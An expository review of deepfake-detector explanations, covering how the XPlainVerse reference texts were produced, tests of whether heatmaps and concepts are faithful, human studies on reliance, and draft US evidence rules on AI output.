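A score of 0.42 measures agreement with another text, so its meaning depends on who wrote that text and what they knew. In *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) describe the dataset behind the competition. They had AI models edit genuine photographs, for instance by adding a construction crane to a street or changing the number on a microphone from 14 to 99. Other models compared each result with the original and discarded about 56.5% of the candidates because the edit was missing or other changes dominated.

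A vision-language model then wrote the detailed reference explanation. It was given the fake, the original photograph, the editing instruction and the list of differences, and was instructed to write as if it had seen only the fake. The reference is therefore likely to name the right object, but the flaw it describes is less certain, because the model was given the answer and had to produce a reason that fitted. For the microphone, it wrote that the digits were unnaturally sharp and flat. Someone who saw only the fake might have found nothing wrong with them. Every fake in the dataset has a text explaining why it looks fake, but in a small study with 21 of the fakes, people judged them real in 45% of their ratings and manipulated in 46%.

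The language model that computes the grounding scores is not given the picture either. It compares the system's explanation with the reference, under instructions to match them leniently. A system can therefore get credit for repeating an imaginary flaw from the reference and lose marks for finding a real one that the reference left out. The Ljubljana developers raise the second problem, since each picture has only one reference.

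People who describe the same fake also disagree. Narang and colleagues had five annotators independently explain ten fakes, with the originals beside them. On the same two measures, the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.50 for objects and 0.44 for evidence, almost the same as Pixel Sleuth's 0.53 and 0.42. Pixel Sleuth's evidence score therefore doesn't show that more than half of its evidence was false. But ten pictures are a very small sample, and the comparison favours Pixel Sleuth. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of texts by the same group of models that wrote the references, so it could pick up their habits as well as their evidence.

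The word "sticker" shows how such a habit can spread. The instructions for the short references suggested phrases such as "looks like a sticker" and "looks like a toy". Narang and colleagues print two of these references as examples, one for the crane and one for the microphone, and both use "sticker". The Ljubljana model then learned to overuse it.

The reference explanations for genuine photographs are even weaker evidence. Narang and colleagues asked for a "short, simple, and convincing explanation" of why each picture was authentic, in words a five-year-old could understand. One sample answer cites tiny scratches on a wooden desk. An image generator can also draw scratches, so a system whose explanation matches this one has not found a good reason to believe the photograph is genuine.

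The scores are more useful for comparing one system's results across tests, because the scoring method stays the same. One vision-language model that Narang and colleagues trained had a detection F1 of 96% on fakes from familiar generators and 25% on fakes from new ones. Its wording similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64, but its evidence score fell from 0.36 to 0.20, probably in part because the model called some fakes real and then defended them as authentic. The explanations still read much like the references, so an editor could not have told from the style that the model was finding less of the evidence.

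### Correct reasons that played no part in the verdict

Even a perfect grounding score would not show why a detector labeled a picture fake. Pixel Sleuth's explaining model receives the picture and the detector's label but nothing about how the detector reached that label, so its reasons can be correct even if the detector did not use them.

The contestants had a practical reason to separate detection from explanation, since combining them could make detection much less reliable. The Ljubljana developers also trained a single vision-language model to do both, and it missed 44.8% of the fakes in one test. In another, its detection F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.97 for their separate detector. Combining the two tasks would not necessarily have made the explanations faithful either.

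Connecting the explaining model more closely to the detector doesn't guarantee correct reasons. HIT VIRLAB fed its detector's internal features into its explaining model, but had the lowest grounding scores of the five finalists. The systems differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the connection lowered the scores.

### Deleting the evidence

The most direct test of an explanation's faithfulness is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the detector's verdict changes. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to photographs attached to marketplace reviews, where a forged picture can earn a refund. It blurs the areas that a heatmap marks as most important, measures how far the detector's score falls, and repeats the process with a random map. If blurring random areas lowers the score just as much, the heatmap has not identified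 what the detector used.

One study tested 17 explanation maps, including two controls that ignore the detector, on 200 edited photographs. Twelve maps beat the random one, and eight did so on a second set of 60 fully generated pictures. No version of Grad-CAM, the most common method for explaining deepfake detectors, showed an advantage on either set. This is a serious reason for caution about relying on Grad-CAM, but the study tested only one detector, which uses a different kind of network from the one Grad-CAM was designed for.

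Kuturin and colleagues also measured how well each map matched the region an editing tool had been asked to change. The table shows some of their results for the edited photographs. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

| Map | Extra fall in score compared with a random map | Overlap with the edited region |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.17 |
| Blob in the centre of every picture | No clear difference | 0.46 |
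| Grad-CAM, adapted to this detector | No clear difference | 0.11 |
| Occlusion (hides one area at a time) | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Pool decomposition (traces influence inside the network) | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Region ensemble (combines three maps of connected areas) | 0.16 | 0.47 |

The blob matched the edits well because people and editing tools tend to put important objects near the middle, but it contains no information about the detector. Pool decomposition found areas that influenced the score, but they overlapped with the edit less than random areas did. A map can therefore match the forgery or be faithful to the detector without doing both. The region ensemble did well on both measures, although its overlap was no better than the blob's.

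The result depended heavily on the detector, and also on how the researchers removed the evidence. None of the maps beat the random one on an earlier version of the detector, which had called 96 of 100 edited pictures real. When the researchers replaced areas of the picture with an average colour instead of a blur, some maps went from better than random to worse on that earlier version. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this check on the final detector, and they describe their preferred map as a way to locate edits, not as an explanation.

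Deletion can also miss a real cause when a score is close to 1. A detector converts a weighted sum into a score, and a sum of 9 gives 0.9999 while a sum of 5 gives 0.993. Removing an area could therefore nearly halve the sum but change the score by less than 0.01. Kuturin and colleagues avoided this by measuring the sum itself. Biswas had the same problem and instead ranked the areas by influence, which showed that heatmaps were least faithful where the detector was weakest.

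The same idea works for sound. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (2025) proposes using noise to replace the moments a heatmap marks as most important, then doing the same to the least important ones. If the heatmap is faithful, replacing the most important moments should cause many more errors. The paper also proposes checking whether the heatmap marks the fake seconds in recordings that are only partly fake. This is a good test of localisation but a doubtful one of faithfulness, because if a detector reacted to a hum in the genuine part of a recording, a faithful heatmap would mark the hum and fail the test.

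### Switching a concept on or off

Vanian and colleagues tested influences inside a detector for altered faces instead of areas of the picture. They found 16 patterns in the detector's internal calculations, called them concepts, and gave them names such as "fake-mouth" and "real-eyes". They then combined the concept values from one picture with the rest of the calculation for another. In 87% of cases, the detector's verdict matched the one for the picture that supplied the concepts.

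That is good evidence that the concepts affect the verdict, but the 87% should be compared with the result expected by chance. About 78% of the test pictures were fake, so if Vanian and colleagues paired them at random, the two pictures in a pair would have had the same label about 66% of the time. The researchers also changed selected concepts in pictures that the detector had misclassified, and corrected 99.8% of its mistakes. But like the developers of DF-CBM, they already knew the right answers, so this doesn't show that a user could find the mistakes.

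The names are also easy to misread. Vanian and colleagues chose them partly from the area where each concept appeared and partly from its effect on the score. "Fake-neck" was present in about 97% of the genuine test faces, and "fake-forehead" in almost all of them. An investigator who read "fake-neck detected" would naturally conclude that someone had altered the neck, which would be a false reason even if the concept accurately reflects the detector's calculation. The results also cover only one detector and one older collection of face forgeries, and Vanian and colleagues do not expect the concepts to transfer to others.

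### Reasons for the wrong verdict

Another test is to give the explaining model a genuine photograph, tell it that the photograph is fake, and ask for the evidence. This requires no access to the detector's calculations. A useful model should sometimes answer that it can find no evidence. If a model gives equally specific and persuasive reasons for true and false labels, its reasons don't support either label.

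The Ljubljana system comes close to this situation whenever its detector makes a mistake. The developers instruct the model to point out visible inconsistencies in pictures labelled fake and signs of authenticity in pictures labelled real. They acknowledge that a wrong label leads the model to produce evidence for the wrong class, but they don't report how convincing that evidence is. In a proper test, people would rate a mix of explanations for correct and incorrect labels without knowing which were which.

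Pixel Sleuth also passes its detector's label to the explaining model. A detection score of 0.942 implies roughly 11,500 wrong labels among the 200,000 hidden pictures, and the explaining model would have had to justify each wrong label.

### Poor pictures and altered heatmaps

Vision-language models are especially likely to describe artefacts that do not exist, and to make up causes for them, when a picture contains little evidence. Bagaria (2025), in *INSIGHT*, warns of this in small, noisy or heavily compressed pictures. Enlarging the picture with AI may not help, because many enlargement tools add textures and edges that were not in the original. An explanation might then correctly describe a strange edge that the tool added.

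Contestants did work on how poor picture quality affects verdicts. Xu and colleagues raised their detector's F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, largely by training it on blurred, noisy and compressed copies. They did not break down the explanation scores by picture quality, so their results don't show whether the explanations became equally robust. An editor with a blurred copy from a messaging app should be more sceptical of a detailed explanation than one with the original, even if both copies get the same label.

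Anyone with the detector and an ordinary image program can also use compression to check whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose a detector calls the café photograph fake, then real after someone saves it again at slightly lower quality. The missing shadow cannot have decided the verdict, because the shadow is missing from both copies. Kuturin and colleagues put 3,000 pictures through eight sequences of saving and compression, and their final detector's verdict depended on the sequence for 33% of the pictures and 59% of the generated ones.

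Someone may also change a heatmap on purpose. Kuturin and colleagues cite earlier research on other image classifiers, which found that changes too small to see could disrupt heatmaps. A verdict depends on the detector's score, while many heatmaps depend on how steeply that score would change if each part of the picture changed. Two nearly identical pictures can therefore have the same score but very different slopes, and so different heatmaps. A forger who could not get a fake classified as real might still move the red patch from the pistol to the cup, then point to the obviously genuine cup to discredit the correct verdict. Comparing maps from several methods, or from slightly altered copies of the picture, could reveal that a map is unstable, but agreement between them would not prove that it is faithful.

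### Whether a wrong reason is still useful

Defenders of explanation can accept much of this and still argue that a wrong reason is better than none, because someone can refute it. Craig Silverman did so with the false analysis of the Tehran crowd photograph. Similarly, if a tool flags the number on a microphone as false, a reporter can look for other photographs of the same microphone.

Specific claims are better because readers can disprove them if they are wrong. A reader can check whether "the base of the crane does not touch the ground", but "the lighting seems slightly unnatural" is almost impossible to disprove. Checking five claims at two minutes each would take a third of the half hour that a newsroom may have for an eyewitness video.

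Refuting a tool's reason undermines its verdict only if the reason was faithful, meaning that it produced the verdict. Suppose other photographs show the same number on the microphone, so the tool's reason is wrong. If a separate model wrote that reason afterwards, the detector's score is as reliable as it was before, and the picture could still be fake because of something else. A confirmed reason, however, can prove a forgery even if it didn't produce the verdict. If the original photograph shows that there was no pistol on the table, the reporter has proof that the picture was forged.

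The same problem affects someone who appeals a decision. Suppose a marketplace refuses a refund because its detector flagged a buyer's photograph of a cracked vase, and the heatmap marks the crack. The buyer can photograph the crack again from another angle. But if the heatmap was unfaithful and the crack had nothing to do with the first verdict, the detector may flag the new photograph too. The buyer then needs a person at the marketplace who can look at the vase and overrule the detector.

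## Whether explanations help people judge better

People can overrule a detector only if they notice its mistakes. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice them, mostly by paying members of the public to judge faces online. Explanations often make people trust a detector more and sometimes make their answers more accurate, but there is little evidence that they help people tell its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

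People need some kind of help spotting deepfakes. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake faces and concludes that untrained people often do little better than chance when the fakes are convincing.

### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Appropriate reliance means following a tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so measuring it takes two rates:

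accuracy = q × f + (1 − q) × r

Suppose that people who see only a detector's verdict accept 70% of its correct labels and reject 50% of its wrong ones. If an explanation makes them more trusting, they might accept 85% of the correct labels and reject only 30% of the wrong ones. When the detector is right 90% of the time, this change raises their accuracy from 68% to about 80%, although they catch fewer of its mistakes. When it is right only half the time, their accuracy falls from 60% to 57.5%.

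*Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations*, published in April 2026, tested visual explanations of a detector's advice on a representative sample of 381 UK residents, who judged pictures of faces online. The explanations significantly raised accuracy and trust but did not improve appropriate reliance. People often followed the detector when it was wrong and overruled it when it was right. A bank that measured only its reviewers' accuracy would consider the explanations a success, but a genuine customer whom the detector had flagged as fake would probably be no better off.

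### A heatmap beside a wrong score

In *The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making*, a master's thesis at Brno University of Technology, Brna (2025) studied what people do when a detector is wrong. In the study, 204 people judged 60 faces, half of them fake. Brna chose the faces so that the detector was wrong about half of them. Seventy people had no help, 67 saw the detector's score, and 67 saw the score with a heatmap. The table gives each group's median accuracy.

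| Help | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 60% |
| Score | 78% | 52% |
| Score and heatmap | 78% | 57% |

Seeing the score made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and both effects were statistically significant. Wrong scores lowered accuracy by eight points. The heatmap seems to have reduced that loss by five points, but a difference of that size between the two assisted groups could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

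A measure that takes confidence into account gives slightly better evidence for the heatmap. People gained up to one point for a correct answer and lost up to one for a wrong answer, depending on how sure they were. On the faces the detector got wrong, the typical result was 0.11 points without help, −0.03 with the score, and 0.05 with the score and heatmap. The difference between the last two just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The heatmap may have done more to lower people's confidence in wrong answers than to correct them. The result needs repeating with a broader group, since about 90% of the participants were under 35 and most were men.

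People's reports of how much they relied on the detector did not match their behavior. Those who saw the heatmap reported more reliance than the other assisted group, but they agreed with the detector no more often (61% against 63%). They most often rated the heatmap as only slightly helpful.

As a rough estimate, if the figures in the table held for a detector that was right 90% of the time, people would be right about 71% of the time alone, 75% with the detector's score, and 76% with the heatmap as well. Anyone who always copied the detector would be right 90% of the time. People would probably follow a better detector more often than this estimate assumes, but most of their remaining errors would still come from overruling correct verdicts, which the heatmap did not make less common.

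An earlier and larger experiment found no benefit from heatmaps. In 2023, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues had 1,260 people judge 18 faces alone and then 18 more with a detector's decision, a heatmap, or both (*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*). People were right about 56% of the time alone, and about as often with the heatmap, whether or not they also saw the decision. The decision by itself raised their accuracy to 59%, or 61% when it came from the better of two kinds of detector.

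People generally agreed with the detector more often when they saw both the decision and the heatmap. That was no advantage, because the two kinds of detector were right only about 50% and 60% of the time. The heatmaps may not have contained much information, since Biswas found that heatmaps are least faithful for the fakes a detector handles worst. They were also hard to read, because each was an animation that blended the maps of ten models over ten seconds, which would be difficult to check against a particular ear or tooth. The experiment is good evidence against showing people this kind of heatmap, but weaker evidence against explanations in general.

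### Exaggerating the flaw

Software can also make flaws easier to see. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (2024), Josephs, Fosco and Oliva tested a program that finds artefacts in a fake video and exaggerates their movement, so that the face ripples and warps. In the first study, of about 900 people, those who saw ordinary deepfakes recognised 73% of them, while those who saw the exaggerated versions recognised 95%.

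The advantage was even greater when only a fifth of the videos were fake. People then recognised 55% of the ordinary deepfakes, mainly because they became more inclined to answer "real", but still recognised 95% of the exaggerated ones. This is encouraging for banks, where fakes are much rarer than one in five.

No heatmap in these experiments produced a comparable gain, but the comparison isn't fair. The researchers exaggerated every fake and left every genuine video alone, so whether a face rippled was in effect a verdict that was always right. In their second study, 298 people judged each video, then saw either a written verdict or the program's version of the video, both again always right, and could change their answer. Exaggeration and text worked equally well for easy fakes, but exaggeration led to more correct answers on harder ones because people changed their minds more often.

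Exaggeration is therefore a persuasive way to deliver a correct verdict. Neither study tested what happens when the program distorts a genuine face by mistake. The viewer would see a face that looked plainly fake, and might find that harder to overrule than a sentence saying the face was fake. Showing the original beside the distorted copy would help only if the viewer could tell whether the original had the supposed flaw.

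### Explanations that people like

Some evaluations ask people what they think of an explanation without measuring whether they judge better with it. *LayLens* (2025) describes a tool that rewrites technical explanations in simple language. Fifteen people used it on ten pictures each, and 80% said it improved their confidence in detecting deepfakes. All the pictures were manipulated, so someone who called every picture fake would have made no mistakes.

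Narang and colleagues asked people which of their reference explanations was more useful, and people chose the simple one in 47% of ratings and the detailed one in 38%. The researchers leave it to future research to test whether such explanations help people check a verdict and act on it. Ahmed, Busireddy and Dey (2025) tested explanations on 15 altered or synthetic images in *Enhancing Image Comprehension*, and those with context did better on every measure than those without it. Such a comparison can help a developer choose between two explanations, but it doesn't show that either is better than no explanation.

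In a larger study, *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation in AI fact-checking tools with 406 crowdworkers and journalists, examining both opinions and performance. The explanations made the tools seem clearer and more useful, but did not consistently improve performance and sometimes caused overconfidence. Outcomes also varied more widely because people interpreted the explanations differently. The study covered fact-checking in general, so its results may not apply exactly to deepfakes.

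| Experiment | Accuracy | Trust and confidence | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* | Rose | Trust rose | Did not improve |
| Brna, heatmap added to a score | No clear change (66% against 65%) | People said they relied on the detector more | People overruled more wrong verdicts, possibly by chance |
| Boyd and colleagues, heatmap added to a decision | About 56%, against 59% to 61% with the decision alone | People generally agreed with the detector more often | No separate figures for right and wrong verdicts |
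| Josephs and colleagues, exaggeration instead of text | Rose for harder fakes | Confidence rose for harder fakes | No test, because the verdict was always right |
| Schmitt and colleagues, fact-checking tools | No consistent gain | Tools seemed clearer and more useful | Some overconfidence |

### Error rates and training

Telling people how often a detector is wrong, a possible alternative to explaining its verdicts, barely changed their trust in one study. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, recruited 400 Americans, 390 of whom gave usable answers. They told each person that one detector wrongly flagged 3% of genuine faces and another wrongly flagged 30%. Neither detector existed, and the verdicts attributed to both were wrong half the time. Trust in the supposedly better detector was 3.75 on a seven-point scale,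 against 3.62 for the other, a negligible difference of 0.09 standard deviations.

The stated rates had more effect on what people did. The half of the participants who went straight to the task followed 59% of the "fake" verdicts from the 3% detector and 53% of those from the 30% detector. But they followed only 67% of the "real" verdicts from the 3% detector, compared with 74% from the 30% detector.

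The participants' preference for the 30% detector's "real" verdicts makes sense only if a detector with more false alarms also misses fewer fakes. Lowering a detector's threshold does produce both changes, but the participants had no information about how many fakes either detector missed. Developers who publish only a false positive rate leave users to guess the miss rate.

The remaining participants, who first read two accounts of harm from deepfakes, followed more "fake" verdicts from the 30% detector (63%) than from the 3% detector (57%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who see a high risk prefer an overcautious detector, but this explanation is doubtful because reading the accounts did not measurably change how risky participants thought deepfakes were.

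Boyd and colleagues also simulated a detector that was right 90% of the time. Fifty people who did not know its accuracy were right 63% of the time, and 50 who did know were right 65%. This small difference could be due to chance. Both groups would have reached 90% by copying the detector, so telling people how accurate it was did not persuade them to rely on it fully.

Short training can help people recognize deepfakes even without a detector. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five kinds of lesson, including written guidance on common signs and practice with feedback, in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to tell fake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without making them distrust real images. Feedback also helped the 110 people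 in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), who judged deepfake videos twice. Their accuracy rose by about five points on one collection of videos and nine on another, but reached only 68% on each. Their confidence was still about 12 points higher than their accuracy.

### Combining separate judgements

An organisation can also collect judgements from people and detectors separately and combine them. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian did this with 200 people and 95 detectors in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (2026). Half of the people judged videos from DF40, a standard test set based on YouTube clips, and the other half judged home videos filmed for the study. Half of the videos in each set were deepfakes, and about six people judged each video. The participants did not see any detector verdicts or explanations.

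| Who judged | Accuracy on DF40 | Accuracy on home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74% | 78% |
| One detector, on average | 61% | 54% |
| Several people combined | 89% | 93% |
| All detectors combined | 87% | 61% |
| People and detectors combined | 94% | 92% |

Most of the improvement came from asking several people. The detectors added five more points on DF40 and nothing on the home videos, where they performed poorly. They did little harm there, probably because their combined scores were usually close to the middle and so rarely outweighed the people's judgement. These were research detectors trained on three public datasets, so a good commercial tool might add more.

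The combination of people and detectors also made no confident errors, which Postiglione and colleagues define as scores more than 0.7 away from the correct answer. They attribute this to complementary strengths, because people mostly mistook fakes for real videos while detectors mostly mistook real videos for fakes. They also point out that no video caused a confident error in both groups, but this is little evidence of complementary strengths on DF40. Among about 1,000 videos, the combined people made 19 such errors and the combined detectors made one, so even unrelated errors would have had only about a 2% chance of overlapping. The higher accuracy on DF40 is better evidence that the two groups complement each other.

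A newsroom that can't ask six people about every video could use a simpler method. One person and a detector judge the file separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the detector is right 78% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the detector are both right on 55% of files and disagree on 39%. The second person settles 70% of the disagreements correctly, which adds 27 points, for an overall accuracy of 82%. With a detector that is right only half the time, overall accuracy is 70%, no better than one person alone.

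*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calculated how this method would have performed in ten earlier experiments, including one in which 304 people judged 54 videos with a deepfake detector's advice. In all ten, the method did better than the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When an AI disagreed with someone and was right, that person accepted its answer only 34% of the time, while a second person who had not seen the advice chose the correct answer 71% of the time.

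The method has a serious drawback for anyone a detector wrongly accuses. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the AI's advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The method does better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and results might differ in a live trial if that person knew the first person and the AI had disagreed.

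Four of the ten experiments also tested AI advice with explanations, none of them on deepfakes. The method was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results came from an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 51% of the time. Untrained people do about as badly on the best fake faces, so a second untrained judge might not help much with those.

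### Why the results differ

The tools in these experiments differed widely in accuracy. In Josephs and colleagues' second study the verdict was always right, so anything that made people follow it more often was bound to raise their accuracy. The detectors in the two heatmap experiments were right about half the time, or a little more, so following them more often could hardly help. Comparing an explanation's effect on accuracy across experiments therefore requires knowing the tool's accuracy and both reliance rates.

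Whether people can check an explanation may also affect how much it helps them. The four deepfake experiments that measured the effect of explanations on accuracy all used visual cues, so they provide little evidence about specific written claims, such as that the pistol in the café photograph casts no shadow. Someone could check that claim in seconds, while a viewer shown a red patch over a nose has to guess what is wrong with it. This is a reason to test whether written explanations improve accuracy, especially since they can describe flaws that don't exist.

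People who commit to an answer before seeing a detector's verdict are harder to sway, which protects them from wrong verdicts but also leads them to ignore correct ones. In the Brno experiment, people saw the detector's score alongside the face, so the score could influence their first impression. In an experiment that Josephs and colleagues cite, people who had already judged a video changed their minds only 12% of the time after seeing a detector's estimate. Josephs and colleagues also found that, among people who were equally accurate on their own, the more confident ones revised their answers less often.

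Finally, novices and experts may use explanations differently. Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that visual explanations did not change people's performance or confidence when they matched images. Participants who knew more about AI did better and relied on the explanations less. In the 2024 experiment on false news articles, written explanations helped crowdworkers but not journalists. Novices can gain a lot by following a good tool, but experts start with more correct answers, so a bad tool can turn more of their correct answers into wrong ones.

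### A trial with the people who decide

None of these experiments recruited forensic examiners, bank reviewers or jurors, though a few included journalists. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes a role-playing study in which 24 US journalists handled breaking news with access to a detector. They tried their usual methods first, such as contacting established sources, and sometimes turned to the detector when they ran short of time. A few relied on it too much, especially when its result matched their first impression.

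The closest evidence on whether explanations help trained experts comes from medicine. In one of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, dermatologists did no better with explained advice on skin cancer than with unexplained advice. Forensic examiners might respond differently, because they can test a claimed flaw with other tools.

A trial to settle the question would recruit all three groups and analyse them separately. It would randomly assign people to one of four conditions: no help, a verdict with the tool's error rates, that verdict and error rates plus the tool's real explanation, or that verdict and error rates plus a sham explanation, such as a heatmap from another file. In each condition with a verdict, half of the people would record their own answer before seeing it. If the real and sham explanations had the same effect, people would be responding to the presence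 of an explanation rather than its content. The hotel-review experiment included a similar control, a random heatmap.

Each group should judge files like those it would see in practice. Bank reviewers would see mostly genuine selfie videos, examiners would see both locally edited files and complete fakes, and jurors would see a disputed recording along with other evidence. The researchers would report f and r separately, along with the time people took. An explanation that raised r without lowering f would be a clear improvement. One that raised f but lowered r might improve overall accuracy while producing more wrong verdicts against innocent people.

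Measuring r would require the most participants, because a good detector makes few mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in r from 50% to 60%, each condition would need this many independent answers to wrong verdicts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

Answers from one person are not fully independent. If each bank reviewer saw 20 wrong verdicts and the correlation between one reviewer's answers was 0.1, the trial would need about 56 reviewers in each condition. With a detector that was right 95% of the time, each reviewer would have to judge 400 files to see 20 wrong verdicts. A bank could add these files to the reviewers' normal work over several months. Mock jurors could judge only one or two recordings each, so that part of the trial would need several hundred people in each condition.

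Adding extra wrong verdicts would shorten the trial but could change how people behaved. Boyd and colleagues found that people agreed with 63% of the verdicts from a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, and 48% of those from one that was right 10% of the time, without being told how accurate either was. Reviewers who saw too many mistakes would learn to distrust the detector, and the trial would then measure how they used a worse tool than the one they have at work.

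## What courts ask of an unexplained verdict

In experiments, people often followed a detector when it was wrong, with or without an explanation, so it matters whether a court lets jurors hear its verdict. Suppose a prosecutor has a phone video of an assault. The defendant says AI made it, and his lawyer has a detector's report with a score of 0.94. The judge has to decide whether the video is authentic enough for the jury to see and, separately, whether the detector's output is reliable enough for the jury to hear. She could let jurors see the video without hearing the score.

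In US federal courts, Rule of Evidence 901 governs the authenticity of a video, and Rule 702 governs an expert's opinion about it. The two rules set very different standards. Most states have similar rules.

### A low bar for recordings and a higher one for opinions

Under Rule 901, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. The judge does not decide whether it is genuine. A neighbour could testify that she filmed an assault, and the defendant could then argue to the jury that she is lying. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the federal judiciary's evidence committee, gave its members an example of how low this bar is. Even if one side credibly alleges that a video is a deepfake, the other can currently get it to the jury by calling a witness who recognises the people in it. A competent face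 swap would pass that test, because the forger wants people to recognise the face.

Rule 702 sets a much higher standard for an expert's opinion. The party offering it must show the judge that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

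An expert who relied on the 0.94 would have to defend the detector on these points. A validation study would help show that the method is reliable. It is harder to defend applying the method to this case, because the study would have to include files like this one. The other side could then question the expert about false alarms. None of the four conditions requires a heatmap or a written rationale.

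Rule 702 does not clearly apply to a police officer who uploads a video to a website and reads the result to the jury, because she offers no expert opinion of her own. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that American evidence rules mostly cope with AI, but that no rule squarely stops a victim or an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

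Bellin's title refers to a "hearsay solution". The hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside court, largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that Capra advises, thought the rule probably did not apply, since nobody could cross-examine an AI process anyway. It preferred to hold the output to the same standard as an expert's opinion.

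### Three versions of an answer in Rule 707

The committee had worried about unexplained systems from early on. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reports that Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member, said there might soon be no witness who could explain how a machine learns. "This doesn't mean it's not reliable," he said, but it would be hard to apply the usual *Daubert* analysis to such a machine.

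In August 2025 the judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for public comment. The draft would have required anyone offering "machine-generated" evidence without an expert to meet Rule 702's four conditions if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some feared that the rule would become a way to admit AI evidence without an expert.

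The committee kept revising the explanatory note during the comment period. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes a version under which a court should usually reject the output of a process that nobody can explain, but could accept it if validation studies showed a low error rate. This was close to the view that measured accuracy matters more than explanation. The committee also tentatively approved a passage endorsing a jury instruction on machine evidence, much like the one judges may give about experts.

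In May 2026 the committee moved towards requiring an expert. Its redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof. Committee members preferred this version to one that would always require an expert to establish reliability, and to another that would also require the expert to testify at trial.

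Under the redraft's note, courts should still reject unexplainable processes in most cases. They can still accept one on the basis of validation studies, but the party offering the evidence now has to show "through an expert" how the machine was trained. Elsewhere, the note says that convincing validation tests might sometimes be enough without an expert. The two passages do not fit together perfectly, but the most natural reading is that a judge might excuse the expert for a well-understood system and should want one for a neural network whose workings nobody can describe.

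Even then, the expert would not have to say why the detector gave this video 0.94, but she would have to explain how its developers trained it, how often it errs and why those error rates apply to the video. A detector could meet this requirement without giving any explanations, and could fail it even if it produced a fluent paragraph about an unnatural jawline. The note lists several questions for the judge, and the table applies them to detectors.

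| Question in the draft note | What it could mean for a deepfake detector |
|---|---|
| Do the training data suit the people in this case? | Whether the developers used enough recordings in the speaker's language or of similar faces |
| Has someone validated the process in similar circumstances? | Error rates for files with the same compression and from similar devices |
| What records does the system keep, and can anyone reproduce the output? | Whether the version that gave the score still exists, with the same threshold |
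| Have independent bodies evaluated it, and can the opponent gain access? | Whether the vendor's licence lets researchers and defence experts run their own files |
| Does the opponent know enough about how and why it works? | How it was trained, its known weaknesses and what its makers count as "fake" |

A vendor that updates its detector every month and deletes the old versions would struggle to answer the question about records, however accurate the detector was. So would a vendor whose tool gives different written reasons each time someone runs it.

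According to the note, once a judge admits AI evidence, jurors might not see the expert who satisfied the judge, and a machine cannot answer questions. The opponent could present contrary reports or show that the system had given inconsistent results. The committee was still concerned about the lack of cross-examination, and it suggested telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and is not reliable merely because a machine produced it.

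The Justice Department would prefer not to have Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that judges can already demand an expert, and that AI evidence offered without one was still a future problem. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, and AI that searches the copy for patterns or relationships. A deepfake detector belongs with the second kind because it infers something about a file that the file does not record.

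### Two steps for a suspected deepfake

Rule 707 would not change the low bar for recordings. The committee's other draft, Rule 901(c), would raise it when someone has good reason to suspect AI. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) described Rule 901(c) as prepared but not approved.

Under the draft, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If the judge agrees that a reasonable person could find the item fabricated, the party offering it must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's testimony that she knows the recording is genuine will not ordinarily be enough, because a good deepfake may have fooled the witness too.

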